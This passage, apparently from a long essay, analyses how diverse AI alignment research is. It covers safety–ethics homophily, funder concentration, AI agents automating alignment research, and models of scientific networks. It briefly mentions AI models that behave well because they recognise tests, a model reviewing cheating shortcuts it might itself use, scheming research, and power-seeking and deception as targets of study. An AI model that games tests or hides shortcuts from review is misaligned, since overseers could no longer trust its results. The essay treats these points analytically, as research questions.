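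Roytburg and Miller measured homophily, the tendency of researchers to work with members of their own group. Overall, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics, compared with 73.5% of those involving a safety researcher and 68.2% of those involving an ethics researcher. The last two figures are lower because a collaboration between the groups counts against each group, but only once in the total. The three percentages are consistent with about 277 collaborations within safety and 214 within ethics for every 100 between them. If researchers with those numbers of collaborations had chosen partners at random, about 51% of collaborations would have stayed within a group, so the divide is large. Roytburg and Miller also found the divide when they compared the network with randomly shuffled versions.

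However, those ratios have no separate category for the 51% of authors in the network whose papers included keywords from both subjects. The calculation seems either to ignore these authors or to assign each of them to one side. The field is therefore less divided than 83.1% suggests, although some of them may have done no more than use a word from each list.

Roytburg and Miller also concluded that the links between safety and ethics researchers are fragile. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest coauthor chains between the two groups. But the figure was still 53% when Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels. Most of this dependence on a few people therefore comes from the shape of the network, and would appear however the authors were divided.

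Two research communities can be divided without either being uniform. A hundred safety researchers who all use the same method would have the same homophily as a hundred who each use a different one, if both groups co-wrote papers with ethics researchers equally often. On Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition of AI safety, which includes much of ethics, the divide is even a sign of variety, since the field contains two communities that disagree about which harms matter most. Measuring uniformity among safety researchers would require looking for subgroups within safety, as Önder and Terviö did among economics departments.

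No single organization wrote most of the conference papers. MATS led 48 of them, the Montreal institute Mila 46 and Google DeepMind 42, which is about 2% each, though the classifier overcounted Mila's. Counting every paper with at least one author from the organization makes frontier labs look more important, with 107 papers for Google DeepMind, 74 for OpenAI and 51 for Anthropic. Summerfield and colleagues' complaint about a small set of overlapping authors concerned only research on scheming. That topic had 34 conference papers, so a few active people could dominate it without affecting the totals for the field.

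### Funders, counted in two ways

Philanthropic money is much more concentrated than topics or authors. According to a mid-2026 list of AI safety funders, Coefficient Giving gave an estimated $400 million in 2025, or 72.6% of the total of about $551 million. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed $60 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund $35 million and the Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic $30 million. Squaring each funder's share and adding the squares gives 0.547, of which Coefficient Giving accounts for 0.527. One divided by 0.547 is about 1.8, so the money was slightly more concentrated than if two donors had each given half.

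The forecasts for 2026 add up to about $1.8 billion and give an effective number of about 2.65. Most of the increase in the effective number depends on the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. It made no grants for AI safety in 2025, but the list's compiler expects about $250 million from it in 2026. Without the foundation, the effective number would be 2.1. The field may therefore depend less on one donor but more on money from a company whose models it studies.

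These figures are rough. Some rows overlap, because Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot Impact, which makes its own grants, and another fund on the list gives some of its money through Manifund, an online grant platform. Funders listed separately can also share a donor. Lightcone Commons, a new fund, got its first money from Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund, who each have their own row or fund another funder on the list. Counting overlapping funders as separate makes the effective number too high. The $400 million covers only grants that Coefficient Giving has published, so its true share may be even larger.

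Small projects have more choice of funders than these totals suggest. Someone who needs $25,000 to try an idea can ask several, though an organization that needs $2 million a year has few to ask. Manifund made 234 grants from $6 million in 2025, while Coefficient Giving made 226 from $400 million. Across the four funders whose number of grants is known, the effective number of funders was 2.9 when measured by grants.

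Funding looks very different in the dataset of events from 2005 to June 2026, which records 79 grants worth $763.6 million. Philanthropists gave about $415 million of this and governments $339 million. The largest government entries are $159 million for the UK's AI Security Institute and its research programs and $74 million from ARIA, a British agency for ambitious research. The effective number of funders in the dataset is about 6.7.

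| What the count covers | Largest share | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropic money, 2025 | Coefficient Giving, 73% | 1.8 |
| Philanthropic money, 2026 forecast | Coefficient Giving, 56% | 2.65 |
| Number of grants from four funders, 2025 | Manifund, 41% | 2.9 |
| Grants and government programs, 2005 to mid-2026 | Open Philanthropy, 23% | 6.7 |
| Conference papers by topic, 2019 to 2026 | Interpretability, 28% | 6.1 |

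Part of the gap between 1.8 and 6.7 is real, because the funder list leaves out governments. But the event dataset often records a government's announced budget as if it had already been paid out. Canada's $36.5 million, for instance, is for five years. The dataset also misses most of Coefficient Giving's spending. It contains only $177 million of the donor's individual grants over the whole period, less than half of the amount the funder list shows for 2025 alone.

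Coefficient Giving's yearly totals up to 2024 come to about $305 million. Adding its $400 million for 2025 and leaving everyone else's figures unchanged raises its share to 55%, reduces governments' share from 44% to 26%, and lowers the effective number to about 3. This is a rough correction, and the sources probably define AI safety differently, so the exact figures shouldn't be given much weight. But governments have clearly become a substantial second source of money, and the claim that they have overtaken philanthropy looks doubtful once the largest donor's recent grants are included.

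Neither count includes what frontier labs spend on their own alignment teams, which may help explain why grants and papers match so badly. The event dataset records only about $1 million in grants specifically for interpretability, the largest topic at the conferences, although many general grants must have paid for some of it too. Of the roughly 2,300 safety papers whose text the compilers could retrieve, only 120 (about 5%) credit Open Philanthropy, while ten credit the Long-Term Future Fund and eight credit the Future of Life Institute. A donor can dominate philanthropy in a field and still pay for only a small part of its published research. Its influence would then be greatest over nonprofits and training programs, which have fewer other sources of income.

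Some funders also build the models that their grantees study. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI finance the AI Safety Fund, along with philanthropists including Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences. One of the fund's aims is independent testing of frontier models. The Forum, which those four companies founded, took over the fund after the separate institute that first ran it announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The fund is small, at $9.2 million, but the event dataset lists it as an additional funder, even though Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences have their own entries and the companies build the models that its grantees test.

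### Studying the same models

Alignment researchers who all study the same few AI models are in a similar position to the flood forecasters who relied on one satellite record. If those models happen to reveal their plans in their written reasoning, for example, laboratories on several continents could independently conclude that reading a model's reasoning is a reliable way to detect misbehavior. Their agreement would look like strong confirmation, even though the method might fail on a future model that works differently.

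Nobody seems to have counted which models alignment papers use. Papers normally name their models, so a count would be fairly easy to make, and it would give an effective number of models to compare with the effective number of topics. For now, the evidence comes from attempts to reproduce one model's results in another.

One such attempt failed. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues looked for better ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision, using two small models from the Chinese company Alibaba. One of their best methods closed 78% of the performance gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct answers. When they tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, it improved the result by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. They suspect they didn't draw the necessary information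 out of Claude in the right way, but they also say that such methods tend to exploit features of the particular models and data used to find them.

Other results have carried over better. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception, flattery and revealing private information, in five small open models from different developers. The best methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Findings from a shared model can therefore be reliable, but a result that nobody has tested on another model deserves less confidence, even if many teams have repeated it on the same one.

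### Letting models do the research

In both studies, AI agents proposed the methods and ran the experiments. Each agent, built on Anthropic's Claude, read about the problem, chose an idea, wrote the code, trained a model and shared the results. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour for each agent, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher. If such agents do a large share of alignment research, it will matter a great deal whether they approach problems in similar ways.

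Wen and colleagues saw this happen when they ran nine copies of Claude in parallel and sorted their ideas into eleven families of methods. Copies given the same instructions soon concentrated on a few families, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. According to Anthropic's *automated alignment researchers*, each copy in a second run got a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or changing how much weight each piece of data received. These copies kept exploring more kinds of methods, improved faster and finished with a better result. After five days they had recovered 97% of the gap, while two human researchers who spent seven days adjusting earlier methods had recovered 23%.

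*Beyond Parallel Sampling* (2026) reports that when AI agents running on the same model search for the answer to a question in parallel, they tend to begin with nearly identical queries, then find overlapping evidence and make related mistakes. The paper's method generates many possible first queries and starts the agents from the ones that differ most. This raised scores by five to seven points on questions that require several pieces of evidence, using the same amount of computing.

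Chen and colleagues found even stronger convergence across 1,601 proposed methods. On flattery, 98% of the proposals trained the model on its own answers that did not flatter the user. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model to favor the better of two answers. Chen and colleagues think the agents followed whatever approach dominated the published literature. However, the agents switched to another training method once it worked better for jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules) and for hidden uncertainty.

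In this study, greater variety did not go with better results. Five agents that each started from a different human researcher's idea did no better than usual. Wen and colleagues may have found an advantage for varied starts because they studied a different problem. Earlier methods for weak-to-strong supervision had performed badly, whereas the literature already contained effective treatments for flattery, so there was little to gain from looking elsewhere. Wen and colleagues also compared only one team of agents in each condition, so some of the advantage may have been luck.

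The agents may have been similar because they were copies of one model, because they read the same survey of the literature, or because they could see one another's results on a shared forum. Human researchers with one reading list and one forum might converge too. AI judges rated the human ideas no more original than the best AI methods. For flattery, the human ideas scored 36 out of 100 and the AI methods 39. For power seeking, the scores were 41 and 42. When Chen and colleagues made the agents discard unsurprising proposals, the agents' scores rose to 64 for flattery and 66 for power seeking. In a separate audit, the more original method did much better on power seeking but worse on flattery.

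*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) suggests that research by AI agents doesn't have to be less varied than research by people. The study reused an experiment in which 73 human teams had analyzed the same data to find out whether immigration reduces support for social policy, and gave the task to Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex twenty times each. Per run, Codex tried about as many statistical models as a human team did (18 compared with 16), and Claude Code tried 53. Codex's methods were also about as varied as the human teams'. No AI analysis was identical to any human one, and the estimates were mostly similar to the human teams'.

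Codex used the simplest standard kind of regression in 95% of its runs and almost never used the main alternative, while Claude Code used each of them in 70% of its runs. A field that uses AI from several companies may therefore get some variety without special effort. But when the two systems had to combine several survey questions into one scale, both produced results that differed from the human teams' in the same direction, so using both companies' models wouldn't have revealed the difference. This probably happened because the systems chose the questions more uniformly than people did.

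They were more vulnerable when interpreting the results. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to look for findings that supported the hypothesis, its estimates hardly changed, but the share of runs that reported support for the hypothesis rose from 10% to 90%. Twenty human teams might each have responded differently to such an instruction. Here, one line in a prompt changed the conclusion of most of the copies, so the variety in their methods gave little protection.

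Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry about this kind of shared error in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. Before releasing a powerful model, a company would combine many research results to judge whether the model was safe. If AI agents did the research, their shared training and data would make their errors correlated in ways that human researchers' errors are not, and there might be too many results for anyone to trace the correlations. People could then become confident in a dangerous model even if no agent had tried to deceive them.

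Extra copies of an agent may add little information. Suppose that several agents each estimate how much a new training method reduces deception, and that the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging *n* of these estimates is then as informative as averaging *n*/(1 + 0.5(*n* − 1)) independent ones. Nine estimates are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to slightly less than 2. Nobody knows the true correlation for alignment research. Measuring it would require problems with known answers, to check how often different agents, and different people, are wrong on the same problems.

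The risk grows when one model has several jobs. In Chen and colleagues' main experiments, Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, checked the code for forbidden shortcuts and reviewed suspected cases of cheating, confirming 39. If it failed to recognize some shortcut as cheating, it could use that shortcut in its own methods and then miss it in review. Anthropic's models have also begun to work on their own successors. In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which then scored almost as well on the audit as the released version. An assumption could pass from one generation to the next this way. Having a person or another company's model do the review could reduce the danger.

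Researchers also use language models to study the field itself. They used one to sort the conference papers into topics, another to select papers for the study of safety and ethics, and Claude to group the agents' ideas into families. If language models tend to rely on the same words in an abstract and miss the same unusual ideas, these measures of variety could share an error too.

### Different topics with one assumption

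Researchers can change their goals while their topic label stays the same. Google DeepMind's team gave up complete reverse-engineering for what *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls pragmatic interpretability, and adopted new goals and a new standard of evidence. A classifier would still label the team's papers as interpretability, so the effective number of topics would stay at 6.1 even if the variety of approaches had increased.

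Topic counts can also make research look more varied than it is. Chen and colleagues gave equal attention to ten kinds of bad behavior, so their project's effective number of topics is ten. But every method in the main experiments trained a small model for about half an hour, and was counted as successful if the model then did well on standard tests and in conversations of up to five turns. The work on all ten topics therefore assumes that bad behavior will show up in short tests. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures may appear only after an AI agent has been working for days. If the dangerous failures appear only then, the project could succeed on all ten topics and still miss them.

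None of the existing counts would detect such a weakness across the field, because papers, grants and fellowship projects rarely list what must be true for them to be useful. A funder could require each applicant to name the two or three assumptions whose failure would make the project useless, then publish how many projects depend on each one. Applicants would leave out assumptions they took for granted, so people who reject the field's usual views would also need to read the proposals.

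## Whether keeping groups apart helps a field find the truth

Counting how many projects depend on each assumption would be worthwhile only if variety makes a field more likely to succeed. Philosophers and economists have studied this question with mathematical models, and psychologists have studied it by giving groups puzzles to solve. Their work strongly supports trying several approaches at once on hard problems, but the case for keeping researchers from hearing about one another's results is much weaker.

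### Why some researchers should pursue the less promising approach

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher imagined a group of chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can photograph it with X-rays, or make guesses and build models. Everybody agrees that X-rays are more likely to work, so they all use them, and they "are still working on the problem". Each chemist made a sensible choice, but the group would have done better if some had built models.

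The reason is that extra people help less and less once a method has plenty of them. In the simplest version of Kitcher's mathematics, *n* chemists who use the same method have a chance of success of

*p*(1 − *e*^(−*kn*)),

where *p* is the chance the method would have with unlimited staff, and *k* is how quickly extra people help. Suppose there are 20 chemists, *p* is 50% for X-rays and 30% for building models, and *k* is 0.2 for both. If everyone uses X-rays, their chance of success is 49%, so they have almost nothing left to gain from that method. If 11 use X-rays and 9 build models, the chance is about 70%. (Kitcher assumed that at most one of the methods can succeed, so the two chances simply add up.)

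Dividing the work isn't always best. If there were only two chemists in this example, both should use X-rays. Kitcher also considered methods that achieve little until enough people work on them. If a field has no more people than one such method needs to reach its full potential, they should all use the better one. If it has more, but too few for both, dividing them can still be best when the methods are about equally promising, even if neither then reaches its full potential.

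Ambition can produce roughly the right division. Suppose the chemists care only about a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. When all 20 use X-rays, a chemist who switches to building models will have that method to herself, which more than doubles her chance of the prize. Others will follow her until 14 use X-rays and 6 build models. The group's chance of success is then 68%, close to the best possible. But if a method needs several people before it achieves anything, nobody gains by switching alone. Kitcher suggested that laboratory directors could solve this problem, because they can move a whole team at once. A research school can likewise give an unpopular approach enough people for a fair trial.

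Kitcher thought a field may even benefit from people who are being unreasonable. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have proved that no force could move the continents. But a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory of continental drift, which turned out to be right. Kitcher thought geology was better off with this stubborn minority than if everyone had followed the evidence available at the time.

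None of this requires groups to be unaware of one another's work. The chemists who want the prize divide their work well because they know what everyone else is doing.

### How shared bad luck can end a good line of research

The philosopher Kevin Zollman made the case for limiting contact. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), he adapted a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. Doctors have an old treatment whose success rate they know, and a new one that may be slightly better or slightly worse. The model then repeats these steps:

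1. Each doctor starts with a random belief about how likely the new treatment is to be better.
2. She uses whichever treatment she thinks is better on a batch of patients.
3. She looks at her own results and those of the colleagues she is connected to, and updates her belief by the rules of probability.
4. Everyone chooses again. The simulation ends when all the doctors use the old treatment or all are more than 99.99% sure that the new one is better.

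Doctors learn nothing about the new treatment by using the old one. So if they all go back to the old one, they will get no further evidence to show them that they made a mistake.

Zollman gave an example with four researchers, who think the new treatment has a 33%, 49%, 51% and 66% chance of being better. Only the last two try it. It is better, but each of them has a 40% chance of getting a discouraging result, so there is a 16% chance that both do. If that happens and all four hear about both results, their beliefs fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. Everyone is now below 50%, so nobody uses the new treatment again. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her belief would have fallen to about 56%, and she would have run another trial.

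Zollman then compared larger groups in which everyone sees everyone's results (a complete network) with groups in which each researcher sees only those of two neighbors (a ring). Rings settled on the better treatment more often but took much longer. With ten researchers and a new treatment that worked 50.1% of the time, compared with 50% for the old one, the complete network got the right answer in about 89% of simulations and the ring in about 97%.

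He also tried every possible network of up to six researchers and found that networks with fewer links were generally more reliable. When the new treatment had disappointing results, about four times as many people switched treatments in a six-person network where everyone was linked to everyone else as in the most reliable one. With fewer links, it was more likely that somebody would continue with the new treatment until better results arrived.

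Contact can also reduce experimentation because people who expect a neighbor to make a discovery have less reason to experiment themselves. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn (2022), in *Experimentation in Networks*, modeled people who think ahead in this way and learn from their neighbors' successes. In their model, the group as a whole gathers less information as its network becomes denser. But people also need to hear about discoveries to benefit from them, so they do best with an intermediate number of connections.

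### How narrow the benefit is

The advantage Zollman found for sparse networks depends heavily on the numbers he chose. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated his simulations with a wider range of success rates, group sizes and numbers of patients. For ten researchers who each treated 1,000 patients per round, the ring's advantage fell below 2% when the new treatment worked 51% of the time. At 52.5% there was no advantage. The advantage also shrank with larger groups or more patients per round.

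The ring was never less accurate than the complete network, but it could be far slower. With 100 researchers, and the new treatment again only 0.1 points better, the ring always reached the right answer and the complete network did so 99.12% of the time. But the ring needed an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the complete network.

Rosenstock and colleagues concluded that sparse networks help only when learning is hard because there are few researchers, little data or only a small difference between the options. They noted the odd implication that scientists should share less evidence when they have the least of it. They suggested two better ways to avoid giving up too early, both of which let everyone use all the data. A field could demand more evidence before abandoning a theory, or some researchers could keep testing an option after it starts to look worse.

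A related model supports the second suggestion. Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman studied researchers who sometimes try the option that currently looks worse. The ring performed better when researchers rarely did this, but the complete network performed better when they did it often. If people are already willing to explore, they don't need isolation to make them do it, and contact lets them learn from one another. Rosenstock and colleagues found that the difference between the networks also shrank when the better option was easier to recognize.

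### What happens when people solve puzzles

Zollman's doctors choose between two options, but researchers often have thousands. Economists and psychologists compare this kind of search to walking through hills in fog. Someone who always walks uphill will reach a peak, but a much higher one may be across the valley.

David Lazer and Allan Friedman (2007) simulated problem solvers in such a landscape. Each copied a neighbor's solution if it was better than their own, and otherwise tried a small change. Good solutions spread quickly in fast networks, so groups with those networks did better at first. Groups with slow networks did better in the long run because their members explored several hills before gathering on one.

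Some experiments with people support this. In *Propagation of innovations in networked groups* (Mason, Jones and Goldstone, 2008), people guessed numbers and saw their neighbors' guesses and scores. Members of a group tended to settle on similar answers even when another answer was just as good. Less connected groups seemed to do better on the harder searches. *Learning along with others* (2013) also reports that the best network depends on how difficult the search is. In a data science competition described in *Impact of network structure on collective learning* (2020), groups with slower networks did better in every trial.

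The largest of these experiments had the opposite result. For *Collaborative learning in networks*, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts (2012) ran 256 web experiments in which groups of 16 people searched a map for oil. Groups whose networks spread information faster did better, even though the map had features that should have favored slower networks. *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman 2025), a review of the field, cites the paper among experiments in which limiting information sometimes helped, although the paper's main result was the opposite.

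Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd (2016) studied a task in which people combined ingredients into remedies, building on earlier discoveries. The discoveries followed two separate lines, and the most complex remedies required discoveries from both. In fully connected groups, people copied whoever was ahead, so the group soon lost one of the lines. Partly connected groups kept more variety and produced complex remedies that the fully connected groups never found.

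The tasks differed in what people gained and lost by copying.

| Study | Task | What copying did | Which groups did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazer and Friedman | Simulated search with many good solutions, few of them the best | Improved results quickly but brought everyone to the same hill | Faster networks at first, slower ones later |
| Mason and Watts | People searching a map for oil | Gave people a location they could use at once | Faster networks |
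| Derex and Boyd | People combining discoveries from two lines of development | Advanced one line but made people drop the other | Partly connected groups |

People also didn't behave exactly like the simulated problem solvers, who copied whenever a neighbor was doing better. Mason and Watts explained their result partly by how people chose between copying and exploring. As in Kummerfeld and Zollman's model, a group whose members like to explore can benefit from a fast network without losing variety.

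Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015), in *Facts and Figuring*, gave 16-person groups a complex problem and varied how clustered their networks were, meaning how often a person's contacts were also in contact with one another. People in more clustered networks found more varied information but came up with less varied theories. Researchers who share an office might therefore be good at collecting different facts but explain them in the same way.

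Of these tasks, Derex and Boyd's most resembles a science in which the answer requires ideas from several traditions. The Santa Fe Institute's economics program, for example, combined Arthur's ideas about increasing returns with Holland's algorithms, which the two men had developed separately for years. But the two had to meet eventually, and the groups in Derex and Boyd's experiment also couldn't have combined their discoveries if they had stayed permanently isolated.

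### Ten approaches that fail together

Variety has another benefit that doesn't depend on networks. Suppose a field has ten approaches to a problem, each with an 80% chance of failing. If their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.8^10, or about 11%.

Now suppose that all ten rest on one assumption, which has a 50% chance of being false. If it is false, they all fail. If it is true, each independently has a 60% chance of failing. Each approach still fails 80% of the time, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. Someone who studied only one of them would see no difference from the independent case. But the chance that all ten fail is now 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6^10, or about 50%.

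Even a little variety helps. The table gives the results for some other combinations, in which each approach still fails 80% of the time.

| The ten approaches | Chance that all ten fail |
|---|---|
| All independent | 11% |
| Five rest on one assumption and five on another, unrelated one | 29% |
| Nine rest on one assumption and one is independent | 40% |
| All rest on one assumption | 50% |

This can make a project that looks bad on its own a good addition to the field. Suppose nine approaches already rest on the shared assumption. Adding a tenth of the same kind, with a 20% chance of working, lowers the chance that every approach fails only from 50.5% to 50.3%. Adding an independent project with a 1% chance of working instead lowers it to 50.0%. A reviewer who ranks proposals by their individual chances would choose the project that helps the field less.

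The result depends on how likely the shared assumption is to be false. If it had only a 5% chance of being false, and each approach still failed 80% of the time, all ten would fail about 14% of the time, only slightly more often than if they were fully independent. So two people can agree that most alignment research shares an assumption but disagree about whether this is a serious problem, because one of them is nearly certain the assumption is true.

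As with the flood forecasters who shared a satellite record, separating the researchers would not change these numbers. Contact might even help, because someone who rejects the assumption could point it out to the others.

### How this applies to alignment

Whether alignment researchers should spread out depends on how much time they have, how clearly they can tell what works, and how many developers have to get alignment right.

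A short deadline is a reason to avoid slow communication. In Lazer and Friedman's model, the fast networks were ahead early, so a field that had to stop then would have done better with one. Rosenstock and colleagues' ring of 100 researchers needed about a hundred times as many rounds as the complete network. Nobody knows how long a round would be in alignment research, so we can't use the models to judge whether five years is long or short. A deadline is a weaker reason to avoid trying different approaches, because groups can work on them at the same time and still share their results.

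Clear feedback matters even more, because variety is useful only if people can recognize success. In the example of ten approaches, an average of two work, whether the approaches are independent or share an assumption. If researchers can identify one that works, their chance of success is 89% with independent approaches and 50% with a shared assumption. If they must pick one at random, it is 20% in both cases. Better tests and more varied research therefore help more together than either does alone.

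Alignment researchers get quick feedback on some questions. For example, DeepMind's team could test whether sparse autoencoders detected harmful intent better than a simple baseline did. This resembles the easy cases in Rosenstock and colleagues' simulations, where everyone should share results. But it is much harder to find out whether a method will still work on systems far more capable than today's. Researchers may also give up on a method for such systems before anyone has tested it properly.

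Agent foundations is one possible example. Like the new treatment in Zollman's model, it produces evidence slowly if few people work on it. The comparison is imperfect because alignment has no equivalent of the old treatment, with its known success rate, and because researchers left agent foundations partly for reasons the model leaves out, such as money. Still, the comparison is a good reason to keep a few capable people on a neglected approach even if most of the field has sensibly moved on.

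The network models also leave out errors that every group shares. The doctors' bad luck is random, so it averages out with enough patients. But if AI models behave well because they recognize they are being tested, repeating the same test a thousand times will only make everyone more confident in the wrong answer. Rearranging the network can't fix this. Someone has to use a different kind of test, as Anthropic did when it altered Sonnet 4.5's internal activity and found more misbehavior.

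Finally, one success may be enough in research, if everyone can then use the method that works. But the developers of powerful AI systems must also adopt it, and at that stage the effect of variety depends on what kind of failure would be a disaster. Suppose that five companies each release a system, and that any safety method has a 20% chance of failing.

| | Five independent methods | One shared method |
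|---|---|---|
| Chance that no system fails | 33% | 80% |
| Chance that all five fail | 0.03% | 20% |

If a single failure could kill everyone, as MIRI fears, people would be safer if the companies shared one method, even though the companies would all fail together if it failed. If people could survive one failure and use the other systems to contain the damage, they would be much safer with five different methods. So someone could consistently want researchers to try ten approaches and every company to then use the one with the best evidence. Each company could also combine several methods, which would help in both situations if the methods had different weaknesses.

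### The costs of separation

Groups that don't share results will repeat one another's mistakes. If four teams each need six months to discover that a method doesn't work, together they will spend two years learning what one team could have told the others after six months. Negative results are easy to overlook because a team has less reason to write about a method it gave up on than one that succeeded. When DeepMind announced that it was giving sparse autoencoders lower priority, other teams could reconsider before spending the same effort. Some of them might have been wrong to stop, but they could at least examine the evidence.

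Separation also delays agreement on ideas that are right. Wu and O'Connor (2022) warn in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that methods of keeping a field varied can prevent researchers from quickly agreeing on a successful theory. For example, a stubborn researcher may save a good theory after some unlucky results, but may also defend a bad one for decades. Zollman adds in a 2025 review that some of these methods are especially likely to divide a field into hostile camps.

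Isolated groups also lose critics. Stomach ulcers are the best-known historical example of too much communication, but the case is a better illustration of this loss than of the danger of sharing. Bacteria cause many ulcers, but for decades most doctors blamed stomach acid. In the usual account, they abandoned the bacterial theory because of a large 1954 study in which Eddy Palmer examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria in their stomachs. His staining method was unsuitable for detecting the bacteria. Zollman used the case in 2010 to show how one influential mistake could mislead a whole field.

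Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, checked this account by searching English-language medical papers from the decade before Palmer's study. One search found only ten papers on peptic ulcers that mentioned bacteria, and most of those were about something else, such as infections after an ulcer had burst. Hardly anyone was working on the theory that Palmer supposedly discredited. Papers in other languages might give a different result, and the search can't show why doctors had lost interest.

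Radomski and colleagues also thought the usual account was implausible. A widely read study is more likely to persuade people, but it is also more likely to reach somebody who can spot its error. Two researchers had already pointed out the problem with the stain in 1940, and Palmer cited their paper. Radomski and colleagues doubted that historians would easily find another case in which widely shared misleading results made a field abandon the better theory. Continental drift and Mendel's genetics were also neglected at first, but they don't appear to fit this pattern. Zollman's effect could still occur in science, but without a clear example it is a poor reason to restrict communication.

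Contact is particularly valuable when some of the researchers are biased. Rosenstock and colleagues cite a model by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner in which some participants only try to win others over to their view, and better connected networks did better. Frontier labs have a commercial interest in finding that their models are safe, so alignment researchers have some reason to want results to reach people outside the labs. Summerfield and colleagues could point out the missing controls in research on scheming only because the researchers had published their experiments.

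Much of the danger in communication comes from sharing conclusions without the evidence behind them. Zollman's review explains this with a game in which people guess whether a bag contains mostly red or mostly blue marbles. Suppose ten people take turns to draw three marbles in private and then announce a guess. The first draws two red and one blue, and says red. The second draws two blue and one red. She knows that the first person saw at least two red marbles, so the evidence is tied or favors red, and she says red too. If the other eight also draw two blue and one red, each will reason similarly and say red. All ten will agree, although 19 of the 30 marbles they drew were blue. If they had shown one another their marbles, the third person would already have known that blue was ahead.

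Nobody in this game is foolish or biased. The players need to see the marbles the others drew rather than have less contact. A newcomer to alignment who learns only that most experienced researchers favor interpretability is in the same position as the fourth or fifth player. If those researchers also publish their failed experiments and say what they believed before they talked to their colleagues, the newcomer can judge how much independent evidence is behind the agreement.

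## Which funding and organizational structures keep approaches independent

Researchers who share all their evidence with one another may still depend on a few funders for their salaries. If those funders agree on which projects are promising, a researcher who disagrees may never get to run the experiment that could change the funders' minds. Four questions help compare ways of funding research: who decides, how many people decide independently, how long the money lasts, and whether a rejected researcher can seek funding elsewhere.

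Suppose an unusual proposal has a 10% chance of appealing to any one judge. If five judges have their own budgets and decide independently, the chance that at least one funds it is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. If all five always make the same decision, the chance is still 10%. If three of them always follow the same adviser and the other two decide independently, there are in effect three judges, and the chance is about 27%.

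The length of a grant also affects whether a project survives. Suppose a project needs five years, and its funder reviews it annually and renews it 70% of the time. The chance that it passes all four reviews is 0.7^4, or 24%, whereas a project with a five-year grant needs only one favorable decision. But a five-year grant also funds a hopeless project for all five years.

### Paying people for longer

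The best-known evidence that patient funding can improve research comes from American life sciences. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists funded in two ways. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private charity, appoints scientists for about five years, usually renews them at least once and lets them change topics. The National Institutes of Health, the main government funder, mostly funds defined projects for shorter periods and is less forgiving of failure at renewal.

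The study compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 government-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. HHMI's scientists published an estimated 39% more papers than they would have with ordinary grants, and 96% more papers that ranked among the most cited 1%. They also moved further from their earlier subjects.

HHMI chooses scientists who are already doing well, so they might have outperformed others anyway. Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to prizewinners whose earlier records resembled those of HHMI's scientists, and compared each person's work before and after the appointment. This can't correct for promise that HHMI's judges noticed but that didn't show in publication records. However, HHMI's scientists also published more papers that were cited less than any of their earlier work. Better selection alone would probably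 have led to fewer such papers, so this suggests they were taking more risks. HHMI also gave them more money, and the study can't fully separate the effect of the money from that of the freedom.

These were established scientists, so the results may not apply to an unknown researcher with a strange idea. But the results do suggest that a funder can choose a person once and then let that person decide what to work on, without having to agree with every project it pays for.

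### How reviewers treat unusual proposals

Most funders choose projects, and their reviewers often seem to mark down unfamiliar ones. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) summarizes studies that found the European Research Council penalized high-risk research and a Swiss program gave lower ratings and fewer awards to scientists with a record of novel work. Some earlier research, including work on Dutch physics programs, found little or no bias. But *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) cites a review of 105 studies that concluded that grant reviewers predict later performance weakly at best, and that their clearest documented effect is a bias against innovative work.

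Luck also plays a large part in funding decisions. Wang describes how researchers recalculated the results of an Australian grant competition as if the funder had drawn different reviewers. Of the 2,705 proposals, 620 won money, but 59% of those winners would sometimes have lost. Only 9% of all proposals won every time. Because chance matters this much, a second funder would be valuable even if its reviewers had the same tastes as the first one's.

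One proposed remedy is a "golden ticket", which lets a single reviewer fund a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. It is meant to save good proposals that one expert loves and the others don't understand, which an average score would hide. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has given its reviewers such a vote in one program since 2017, and the US National Science Foundation has proposed trials. In Swiss data, 53 of 239 unfunded proposals had at least one reviewer who scored them above the funding line.

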